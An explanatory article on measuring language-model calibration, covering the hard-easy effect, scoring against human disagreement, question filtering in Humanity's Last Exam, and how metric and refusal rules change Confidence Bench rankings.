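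The same arithmetic applies when the models vary and the questions stay fixed. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated themselves most, while the stronger ones were closer to calibrated or even underconfident. If all models state similar confidence, the ones that make the most mistakes will be the most overconfident, even if weak models are no worse than strong ones at recognizing their mistakes.

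### The dispute among psychologists

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported the hard-easy effect in people answering general-knowledge questions. Each question had two possible answers, so confidence ran from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. People were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier ones. That threshold is suspicious because 75% is also the middle of the scale. Someone who picked confidence levels at random between 50% and 100% would average 75% and produce the same pattern.

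Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu developed this suspicion in 1994. Suppose a person's private judgments are calibrated, but the numbers they state are randomly a little too high or too low. Some answers they give at 100% will have deserved 90%, so fewer than 100% will be right and the person will look overconfident. Some answers they give at 50% will have deserved 60%, so the person will look underconfident. This is regression to the mean, which also explains why very tall parents tend to have somewhat shorter children.

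A forecaster with no such error can also show the effect if it can't see how hard a question is. The model that always stated 80% in the earlier ECE example may have been unable to tell the questions it got right 90% of the time from those it got right 70% of the time. Stating 80% for all of them was then its best policy. If a forecaster has a partial clue to the difficulty and always states its best estimate, *k* equals the share of the variation in accuracy that the clue explains:

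k = variance of confidence / variance of accuracy

The line then reaches zero overconfidence at the forecaster's average accuracy, which is 80% in this example. So a sensible forecaster with limited information can show the hard-easy effect.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute overconfidence on quizzes to how the questions are chosen. People often answer by using a clue that usually works. For example, a capital is usually bigger than another city in the same country, so someone who knows nothing else about Australia might reasonably be confident that Canberra is bigger than Sydney. Quiz writers like questions where the clue fails because the answers are surprising. On a quiz full of them, people would look overconfident even if their confidence matched how well the clue works in ordinary life. When Gigerenzer and colleagues instead drew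 questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities, overconfidence almost disappeared.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the random city questions were easier. People got 72% of them right, compared with 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference. Griffin and Tversky also found that people were overconfident on questions about US states, of which they got between 49% and 68% right.

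Juslin and colleagues reviewed results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered randomly drawn ones. Mean confidence was 73% in both cases, but accuracy was 64% on selected questions and 72% on random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. Griffin and Tversky were partly right that difficulty explained this difference, which shrank but didn't vanish when the review compared only sets on which people got 65% right. On those sets, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

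Juslin and colleagues then asked how much of the hard-easy effect was a by-product of measurement. One source is the end of the scale, since a person who is already at 100% can only err downward. Another is luck in the accuracy figure, as in their example of four equally well-calibrated groups of answers. In data from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy before they corrected for these two problems, and by 0.20 afterward, with a 95% margin of plus or minus 0.27. They describe the effect as nearly eliminated, which fits the estimate, but the margin includes anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to a fall of 0.47, which would still be substantial.

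Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, took a different approach and worked out when the effect must appear. With *f* for average confidence on a test and *d* for the proportion correct, it appears if and only if:

sd(f) · corr(d, f) < sd(d)

Here sd is the standard deviation across tests and corr is the correlation. Dividing both sides by sd(d) turns the left-hand side into the slope of confidence on accuracy, so the condition is equivalent to *k* < 1. Merkle shows that almost every realistic judge meets this condition. Someone who answers at random meets it because the correlation is zero. Someone whose confidence is exactly right for each question also meets it, because luck makes accuracy vary more than confidence from one short test to the next. Merkle concludes that researchers learn nothing about how people form their confidence by finding the effect.

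### Which explanations fit language models?

Merkle's conclusion is about whether the effect is present, not its size. The argument about perfect judges depends on chance variation in measured accuracy, which LifeEval avoids by calculating accuracy from life tables. A perfectly calibrated model would have a coefficient close to 0 on LifeEval, so a coefficient near 1 is evidence that a model's confidence really does fail to respond to difficulty.

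The limits of the confidence scale can't explain much of it either. Juslin and colleagues estimated that people's stated confidence has a random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If a model's true belief were 9.6%, its stated confidence had an error of that size, and anything below zero became zero, its average confidence would rise to about 12%, compared with the LifeEval average of 34%. Rounding can explain even less, since the chat models usually gave multiples of 5%, which moves a number by 2.5 points at most.

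Hidden difficulty is a good explanation for many ordinary questions, since a model may have no way to detect that a familiar-looking trivia question has an unexpected answer. This explanation is less convincing for LifeEval, where the question states whether the guess has to be within one year or 20. A model can't calculate the exact probability without the life tables, but it can infer that a one-year margin is much harder to hit.

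Question selection doesn't explain the LifeEval result, because Michael and colleagues varied age, sex and margin systematically and didn't look for trick questions. It could still explain a lot of overconfidence elsewhere, especially on test sets whose makers keep the questions that models get wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives some support for this. In its experiment, adding a red herring to a graduate economics exam problem hurt performance most when the model had rated the original problem as easy. This resembles Gigerenzer's trick questions, in which a usually reliable clue misleads. Some of the difference may arise because a model that already fails a hard problem can't do much worse with a red herring added.

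Training may also matter. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach models to state higher confidence. In the straight-line model, this would mainly raise *m*. This effect could explain why models are overconfident on average, but not why some respond to difficulty much better than others.

The distinction between *m* and *k* also affects how developers should fix the problem. Telling a model to be less confident, or subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence in every answer, lowers *m* and leaves *k* unchanged. If Model A from the invented example lowered its confidence by 10 points, its a* would fall by 0.10/(1 − 0.5), from 90% to 70%. It would be better calibrated on hard questions but underconfident by 10 points on the easy ones, where it had been perfectly calibrated. Improving calibration on both easy and hard questions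 requires a higher *k*.

A model with a low *k* may still have useful confidence scores within one level of difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts across four models and nine benchmarks, with difficulty held constant. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74, enough to help a user choose which answers to check first.

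## What is the right confidence when people disagree about the answer?

Overconfidence is clearly a fault when every question has a settled answer. On a contested question, the answer key is open to dispute. Test makers usually choose the official answer by vote, as Burleigh did when Khan Academy's experts split two to one, and mark a model correct if it matches the majority.

Suppose a test has many yes-or-no questions, and on each one 60 out of 100 people say yes. A model always answers "yes" with 60% confidence, which is the share of people who agree with it. The test counts the majority answer as correct, so the model's accuracy is 100% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. To get an ECE of zero, it would have to state 100% confidence on questions where 40% of people disagree with it.

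### The case against the majority vote

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes ECE unsuitable for contested questions. They tested the idea on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset that Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published in 2020. Each item has a context and a statement, and 100 people judged whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues chose items on which an earlier panel of five had disagreed.

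Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, an older language model, with an "oracle" that reports how the 100 people voted. They also tried *temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them.

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Its ECE of 0.25 means the most popular answer got about 75% of the votes on average.

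| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Same ranking of answers as people | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The last three rows show the measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead. Each compares the model's probabilities with the human votes on the same question, so none of them needs bins. The *entropy error* compares how spread out the model's probabilities and the human votes are. The *ranking score* is the share of questions on which the model puts the answers in the same order as people do. The *distribution error* adds up the absolute differences between the model's probability and the human share for each answer, then halves the total.

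On a question that splits people 60/40, three possible forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast for yes/no | Entropy error | Same ranking | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 40/60 | 0 | No | 0.20 |
| 95/5 | −0.47 | Yes | 0.35 |

The distribution error detects forecasts that are exactly backwards, which the entropy error misses, and forecasts that are far too confident, which the ranking score misses.

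Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but barely changed its distribution error. It reduced the number of questions with very large errors, but also the number on which the model closely matched the human votes.

Baan and colleagues call the distribution error a proper scoring rule, meaning an honest forecast gets the best expected score. That holds only if the human split is known exactly. With one annotator per question and a true split of 60/40, the expected error of a forecast *p* for "yes" is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. The measure would then favor false certainty, as scoring against the majority vote does. With 100 votes per question the problem is negligible, but many datasets have only three or five. For those, the Brier score against individual votes is safer.

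ECE is reasonable if the question is "Will your answer match the majority?" The oracle should then report 100%, so its 60% is underconfident. But evaluators read the number as confidence in the answer and score it as confidence that the answer matches the majority vote.

### What happens when developers tune on majority labels

Developers often correct a model's confidence before releasing it, usually by fitting the correction to majority labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why this makes the model understate disagreement. They still use ECE, but they count an answer as correct if it matches one annotator's label, drawn at random for each item, and they average the ECE over 100 such draws. A model is then calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence match a randomly chosen annotator's label 70% of the time.

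Take a group of items that split annotators 70/30. The majority label is the same for all of them, so the dissenting 30% disappears from the data. If *p* is the model's confidence in the majority answer, fitting to majority labels minimizes:

−log p

This is lowest at p = 1. Fitting to the human split minimizes:

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7. Majority labels therefore lower the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities. In a simulation with one such group and two groups of clear items, temperature scaling cut the ECE against majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against individual annotators from 0.063 to 0.096. A developer who checked only the ECE against majority labels would think the correction had worked.

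The error grows with disagreement. If a model is 95% confident in the majority answer, its confidence is 5 points too high when annotators split 90/10, 25 points too high at 70/30 and 40 at 55/45. Tao, Luo and colleagues prove this for a model whose confidence is near 100% and doesn't vary with disagreement. The confidence has to be near 100% because a model that was always 90% confident would be further off on unanimous items than on 90/10 ones. In all three comparisons they ran on real classifiers, the average error rose steadily with disagreement. On ChaosNLI, the error averaged 19 to 25 points.

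Their remedy is to fit the correction to the annotators' votes, without retraining the model. The table gives the ECE against individual annotators for one model on each of four datasets:

| | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to one random vote per item | Flexible correction fitted to all votes | Temperature fitted to softened majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photos) | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
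| ChaosNLI | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.051 |

One random vote per item is nearly as good as all of them, because over thousands of items dissenting votes appear about as often as they do in the full set. A developer with a fixed budget can collect single votes on many items, as long as the items are randomly assigned to different annotators. Keeping only the majority vote is a serious mistake because it deletes the dissenting votes.

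The last column shows a method for developers who have only majority labels. The method moves part of each label to the other answers, in proportion to the model's average doubt. It assumes that models are unsure where people disagree, and it can fail. For a second model on ISIC 2019, it cut the ECE only from 0.170 to 0.155.

A more flexible correction doesn't help if the target is wrong. When fitted to majority labels, the flexible method in the table did worse than plain temperature scaling for seven of the eight models.

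The skin-lesion results are weaker evidence than the others because the researchers simulated the doctors' votes. They based the votes on estimates of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, so every melanoma image had the same chance of dissent, whether it was obvious or borderline. All the models are also classifiers with a fixed list of answers, not chatbots that state a confidence. But anyone who fits a curve to a chatbot's stated confidence has to choose between the same targets.

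### Training on the votes

Developers can also use the votes when training the model. A *soft label* gives the whole split, such as 60% yes and 40% no, while a hard label gives only the majority answer. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers with each type of label. Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the human votes on all three datasets. The gap, measured by KL divergence, shrank by 32% on difficult photos, 16% on politeness ratings and 13% on ChaosNLI. (The paper's summary gives 32% as the average, but these figures average 20%.) Accuracy was unchanged on two datasets and rose from 52% to 55% on ChaosNLI.

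As expected, models trained on the votes predict the votes better. A harder test is whether they become less certain on the questions annotators disagree about. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement improved from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model still missed most of the variation in disagreement.

Collecting more votes can also correct wrong labels, which would make soft labels look better than they are. In a study of handwritten digits by Pavlovic and colleagues, new annotations changed the majority label on about 3% of ordinary digits and a third of the blended ones. The researchers separated the two effects by comparing soft labels with hard labels taken from the same new votes. Soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat, but their larger benefit was better calibration on difficult images.

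### Several right answers

Answers can vary even when nobody disagrees, because some questions have several correct answers. If asked to name one part of the "fire triangle", a model can correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen. A model that gives each answer a third of the time should be fully confident that it is right, but a method that measures confidence by how often repeated answers agree would rate it as unsure.

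In an early study, *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) wrote 2,042 questions with more than one correct answer and measured discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between repeated responses had an average AUROC of 0.78, almost the same as on questions with a single answer (0.79). Stated confidence was poor on both (0.59 and 0.62). However, the models had to list every correct answer, so having several correct answers did not by itself make complete responses disagree.

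*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) rewrote 539 questions in several versions, including one with a single right answer and one that accepts any of several. It then compared 16 ways of measuring confidence by how well they rank answers from reliable to unreliable, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On average over five models, all 16 did worse when models were asked for just one answer but several were valid. Stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26, and from second place to last, although it held up well for GPT-4.1.

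A third version removed a key detail so that nobody could tell what the question meant. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one meaning and appeared more confident in their answers than when they got clear questions wrong.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no formula using only a model's answer probabilities can distinguish a model that has learned that several answers are valid from one that has no idea which answer is right. Either model could split its answers evenly among three options. In their experiments, where a score of 0.5 is chance, methods based on the spread or probability of a model's answers scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on ordinary trivia and between 0.49 and 0.67 on two sets of questions with several answers.

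Those scores depend on a debatable target. Tomov and colleagues estimated the "true" distribution of answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, which gives 36% for fuel, 35% for heat and 29% for oxygen. A model that always answered "oxygen" would be right every time but score badly. The proof holds for any target, but a user who wants one correct answer doesn't need a model that varies its answers to match how often Wikipedia mentions them.

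### A share of people isn't a chance of being right

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use the same probabilities to mean two things: how likely the model is to be right, and what share of people would give each answer. The two can differ greatly.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a factual answer, and 100 people each have a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of one another. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of yes are:

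(0.6/0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300 to 1

The right confidence in "yes" is therefore 99.97%, and a model that reported the human split of 60% would be badly underconfident. But people's errors are rarely independent. If 60 out of 100 people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the right confidence in that answer is still zero.

The same 60/40 split can justify almost any confidence, depending on why people disagree. This is the best objection to treating the votes as the truth. ChaosNLI used careful quality control, but one of its items describes a woman making a design on a loom, and 35 of the 100 annotators judged it definitely correct that she was sewing. Some of them probably confused sewing with weaving, and a soft label counts such mistakes the same way it counts real differences of interpretation.

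Better instructions can remove some of the doubt. Baan and colleagues describe two ways to collect labels, which Paul Röttger and others set out in 2022. In the first, annotators give their own opinions, and disagreement shows how people's views differ. In the second, they all apply one written rule, and disagreement suggests that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

The votes also depend on who casts them. A 60/40 split might come from a population in which everyone is torn, or from two equal groups of which 90% and 30% say yes, in which case 60% describes neither group. An evaluator who uses human votes as a target should therefore say how many people voted, how they were recruited and what instructions they had. If large groups differ, the evaluator should also report their results separately.

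Baan and colleagues recommend using a model's answer probabilities to represent people's views and a separate estimate to predict the model's errors. This is easy to try with a chatbot, since a user can ask for both numbers in a prompt.

### Choosing a target

The majority answer is the right target when a vote decides the matter. If a website removes a post whenever two of three moderators object, a system that predicts removals should predict the vote, however close it is. The majority answer is also useful when most dissent comes from carelessness. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is correct 90% of the time.

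For questions about how people will react, the full distribution of answers is better. If 60% of readers would find an email rude, the writer should know that, and a model that assigns 100% to "rude" leaves out the 40% who wouldn't.

A patient with a suspicious mole has little use for the opinions of 100 members of the public, but might want to know how likely a second dermatologist is to agree with the first. The distribution of expert opinion gives that likelihood. Experts are expensive, and if they are split 60/40 on a question, a panel of nine estimates that split with a 95% margin of about 33 points either way, which is too wide to score a single question. Over many questions, though, one randomly chosen expert per question is enough to measure calibration, for the same reason that one random vote per item was enough to tune it.

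Dermatologists can all agree on a diagnosis that a biopsy shows is wrong. When a later event will settle a disputed fact, its outcome is the best target for a model's confidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion at the time. However, evaluators may have to wait years for that outcome, and many disputes are never settled this way. Those that are settled quickly may also be easier than the rest.

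Evaluators should not set a target confidence for some questions, such as whether to build nuclear plants when people agree on the facts and differ only in their values. Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims, but no event could show whether a model's 70% confidence that the plants should be built was too high, and a poll would show only what share of people favor nuclear power. An evaluator can score the model's confidence in the factual parts of such a question and leave its answer on whether to build out of the calibration score.

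### The target can decide who ranks first

Suppose two models answer "yes" to 100 disputed factual questions. Model A always states 95% confidence and Model B always states 60%. On every question, 60% of the public and 90% of experts say yes. Years later, "yes" turns out to be right on 70 of the 100.

| Target | How often "yes" counts as right | Model A's ECE | Model B's ECE | Better calibrated |
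|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the public | 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | Model A |
| Distribution of the public | 60% | 0.35 | 0.00 | Model B |
| Distribution of experts | 90% | 0.05 | 0.30 | Model A |
| Later resolution | 70% | 0.25 | 0.10 | Model B |

The questions, answers and confidences are the same in every row, and the Brier score gives the same four winners. Model A ranks first whenever "yes" counts as right more than 77.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two models' confidences.

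An evaluator who scores models against one of these targets should therefore name it in the prompt with an unambiguous question, such as "What percentage of dermatologists would agree with your answer?" The question "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" could refer to any row of the table, so a model might score worse only because it interpreted the question differently from the person who wrote the answer key.

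## How does the choice of test questions decide who leads?

The designer of a calibration test decides which questions to keep, how many of each kind to include, how to treat refusals and which score to rank models by. Any of these decisions can change which model comes first, even if every model's answers stay the same.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 expert-level questions from more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models already scored over 90% on older tests. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors first tried each question on several leading models. Human experts reviewed it only if the models couldn't answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average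 than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter.

Keeping only the questions a model got wrong is a sensible way to make a hard test, but it distorts the model's measured calibration. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a test builder keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence on those is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so it looks overconfident by 80 percentage points.

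Suppose two other models take the 200-question test. Each would also get 80% of the original 1,000 questions right at 80% confidence. One is a close relative of the filter model and gets half of the 200 wrong, while the other's mistakes are unrelated to the filter model's.

| | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 200 kept | Overconfidence on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
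| Close relative | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Unrelated model | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The three models are equally well calibrated, but the test ranks a model higher the less it resembles the filter. In practice, models' answers vary from run to run, so a filter model gets a few of the kept questions right on a second try.

For a filter model, the gap between confidence and accuracy on such a test is roughly the average confidence it gives to its own wrong answers, so a model that is less confident when it is wrong looks less overconfident. If the filter model had stated 30% confidence on those 200 answers, it would look overconfident by only 30 points. This gap is useful to know, but it doesn't measure calibration on ordinary questions.

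*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases to show the limits of HLE's calibration error. A model that always states 0% confidence gets a perfect score if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible score if they are all right. When nearly every answer is wrong, a model can get a good calibration score just by stating low confidence every time.

### HLE's calibration errors, then and now

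HLE's published calibration error isn't ECE. It squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √(Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (cₖ − aₖ)²)

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the reliability term in Murphy's formula. It gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. A model with a gap of 0.10 on 90% of its answers and 0.90 on the rest has an ECE of 0.18 and an RMS error of 0.30. A model with a gap of 0.25 on every answer scores 0.25 on both metrics, so the first model leads on ECE and the second leads on RMS error.

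*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the models used as filters. The table compares four of them with models that were not used as filters. These are early results, and the models are long out of date.

| | Filter | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
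| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50% |

The four filter models have the four worst errors, as expected from the invented example. But filtering lowers a model's accuracy, not its confidence, and o1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek R1, so most of the 10-point gap between those two must come from o1's higher confidence. DeepSeek R1 also answered only the questions without images, and the developers of Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could have seen HLE's questions before release. The table is consistent with a penalty for filter models but doesn't show how large it was.

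Errors have since fallen a long way. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which sorts by accuracy, has a top score of 54.8% with a calibration error of 39%. Does the lower error mean that models now state more suitable confidence? There is a way to check, because the RMS error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. A model's mean confidence can therefore be no higher than its accuracy plus its error:

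| | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| 1st place by accuracy | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| 2nd place by accuracy | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| 20th place by accuracy | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |

The most accurate model may be as confident as GPT-4o was. Its calibration error is 50 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy is 52 points higher, which could explain the whole improvement. The models in second and 20th place do state lower confidence than GPT-4o did. The one in 20th place has the second-lowest calibration error of the 53 entries that report one.

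The third-place model is almost as accurate as the second-place model (46.44% against 46.50%), but its calibration error is 51%, compared with the second-place model's 20%. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the third-place model as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which nearly ties for first on Confidence Bench's Brier score.

HLE's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, describes how it runs HLE-Diamond in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompt asks for a confidence score, but the company reports only accuracy, overall and for each half. Publishing calibration results as well would take little extra work, since the models already state their confidence.

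### Wrong answer keys pass the filter

Keeping only the questions a model fails also collects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the filter model solves 80% of the other 950. It is marked wrong on 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the filtered set, and human reviewers then have to find them.

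HLE's reviewers didn't catch every error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Phan and colleagues, who created HLE, estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%.

These faults make models look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares results before and after a systematic correction of the test. For Gemini 3 Pro, the changes were:

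| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56% | 49% |
| Revised questions only | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74% | 45% |

On the revised questions, accuracy rose by 30 points and calibration error fell by 29. The model was probably about as confident as before, but more of its answers counted as right. A correction like this helps models that were confidently right more than models that were hesitantly right, so it can also change their ranking.

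### What equal quarters imply

ffrench-Constant and colleagues took a different approach for Confidence Bench. They wrote 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- high-precision maths
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- unknowable questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

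Giving each of the four types of question equal weight is a choice, even though it looks neutral. Few people ask an AI model unknowable questions a quarter of the time, and someone who rarely asks them would want a different weighting.

Some categories also affect the ranking more than others. Nearly all the models did well on maths and were suitably confident, so maths barely separates them. If two models differ by 0.01 on maths and by 0.20 on word lookup, word lookup contributes twenty times as much to the gap between their overall scores.

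The unknowable questions had an odd effect. The strongest models usually stated 25%, the figure the prompt suggests for a random guess, but they were right far more often than that. The questions were evidently easier to guess than their author intended, although a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 28% of them right. At 25% confidence, a model that is right a quarter of the time has a Brier score of 0.1875. A model that is right half the time scores:

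0.5 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.3125

The model that guesses more accurately scores worse because its confidence is now too low. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call these questions the main source of miscalibration in their results. Squared error penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, though they point out that underconfidence is usually safer.

Some results don't depend on how the categories are weighted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than a random guesser's 0.1875 in every category, so no reweighting could bring its overall score below that level. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. The weights might change the order of models with closer scores, but the paper charts category scores only for selected models, so readers can't recompute the full ranking with their own weights.

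A builder can also weight categories equally without giving them equal numbers of questions. Artificial Analysis gives each of the four categories in its index 25%. Within those categories, a set of 91 office tasks and a set of 3,000 factual questions each carry 15% of the total, so one office task counts as much as about 33 factual questions. HLE counts every question equally, which makes maths 41% of the score. If its eight subject groups had equal weight, maths would be 12.5%.

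### The same answers under two scores

Confidence Bench ranks its 15 models by Brier score. Sorting them by ECE instead moves 12 of them:

| | Brier score | Brier rank | ECE | ECE rank | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 1 | 0.069 | 2 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 2 | 0.086 | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 3 | 0.067 | 1 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 4 | 0.076 | 3 | 2.2% |
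| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 5 | 0.091 | 7 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 6 | 0.083 | 5 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 7 | 0.078 | 4 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 8 | 0.096 | 8 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 9 | 0.141 | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 10 | 0.110 | 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 11 | 0.124 | 10 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 12 | 0.198 | 14 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 13 | 0.188 | 13 | 6.5% |
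| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 14 | 0.169 | 12 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 15 | 0.344 | 15 | 0% |

Of the 105 pairs of models, 13 swap places. Many of these swaps, especially near the top, are no larger than the variation between runs. The swap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearer. Opus leads by 0.034 on the Brier score and Sonnet leads by 0.031 on ECE, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.007 for either model on either score. About half of Opus's Brier lead comes from its higher accuracy (74.5% against 70.8%). The rest probably comes from better discrimination, since its calibration is worse. However, repeated runs don't show how the result would change with a different set of 200 questions.

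The human volunteer had a better ECE than any model, at 0.053, and a Brier score of 0.105, just behind the two leading models.

### What to do when a model won't answer

A refusal has no confidence to score, so the test builder has to supply one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count it as a random answer at 25%, which costs 0.1875 on average. GPT-5 Nano refused 112 of its 600 prompts. If its published score of 0.133 includes those refusals, its score on the questions it answered was:

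(0.133 − 0.187 × 0.1875) / 0.813 = 0.120

The same calculation gives 0.120 for GPT-5 High and 0.123 for GPT-5 Mini. Dropping refusals would therefore have lifted Nano from sixth place to roughly level with GPT-5 High in fourth, because Nano skipped almost a fifth of the test.

The 25% rule works less well with ECE. A model that refused every question would have a Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the fifteen real models. Its ECE would be about 0.02, due only to chance, and it would rank first on that measure.

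The rule also counts every refusal as a lack of knowledge. Most refusals came on word-lookup questions, and most of those refusals were over copyright. A model that refuses to quote Harry Potter might have given the right word with high confidence if its developer had allowed it.

Which company's models lose the most points under a rule for scoring refusals depends on the questions. On Confidence Bench, OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models refused most, and Anthropic's hardly ever did. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, only Anthropic's models refused, mostly on a few families of questions. The paper counts refusals, responses that hit a length limit, and technical faults separately from wrong answers. It also calculates how much the scores would change if each kind of non-answer counted as correct, so readers can judge whether the rule matters.

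HLE's rule for missing confidence is much harsher. Phan and colleagues instructed the automatic judge to record 100% whenever a response gave none. When most answers are wrong, each omission adds close to the maximum possible error. Artificial Analysis does not assign a confidence in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Wrong answers lose points and abstentions score zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is likely enough to be right.

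### Saturation

Even if nobody touches a test, its mix changes as models improve, because questions that were once hard become easy. Evaluators call a test saturated when leading models get nearly everything right that they can. Suppose one developer's models always state 90% confidence and another's always state 70%. Both get 95% of easy questions right and 35% of hard ones, and each new generation finds fewer of the questions hard:

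| Questions still hard | Accuracy | ECE at 90% confidence | ECE at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 77% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The more confident models go from far behind to far ahead, although the questions are the same and neither developer has changed how its models state confidence. A chart of calibration over the years would show one developer making great progress and the other improving and then getting worse.

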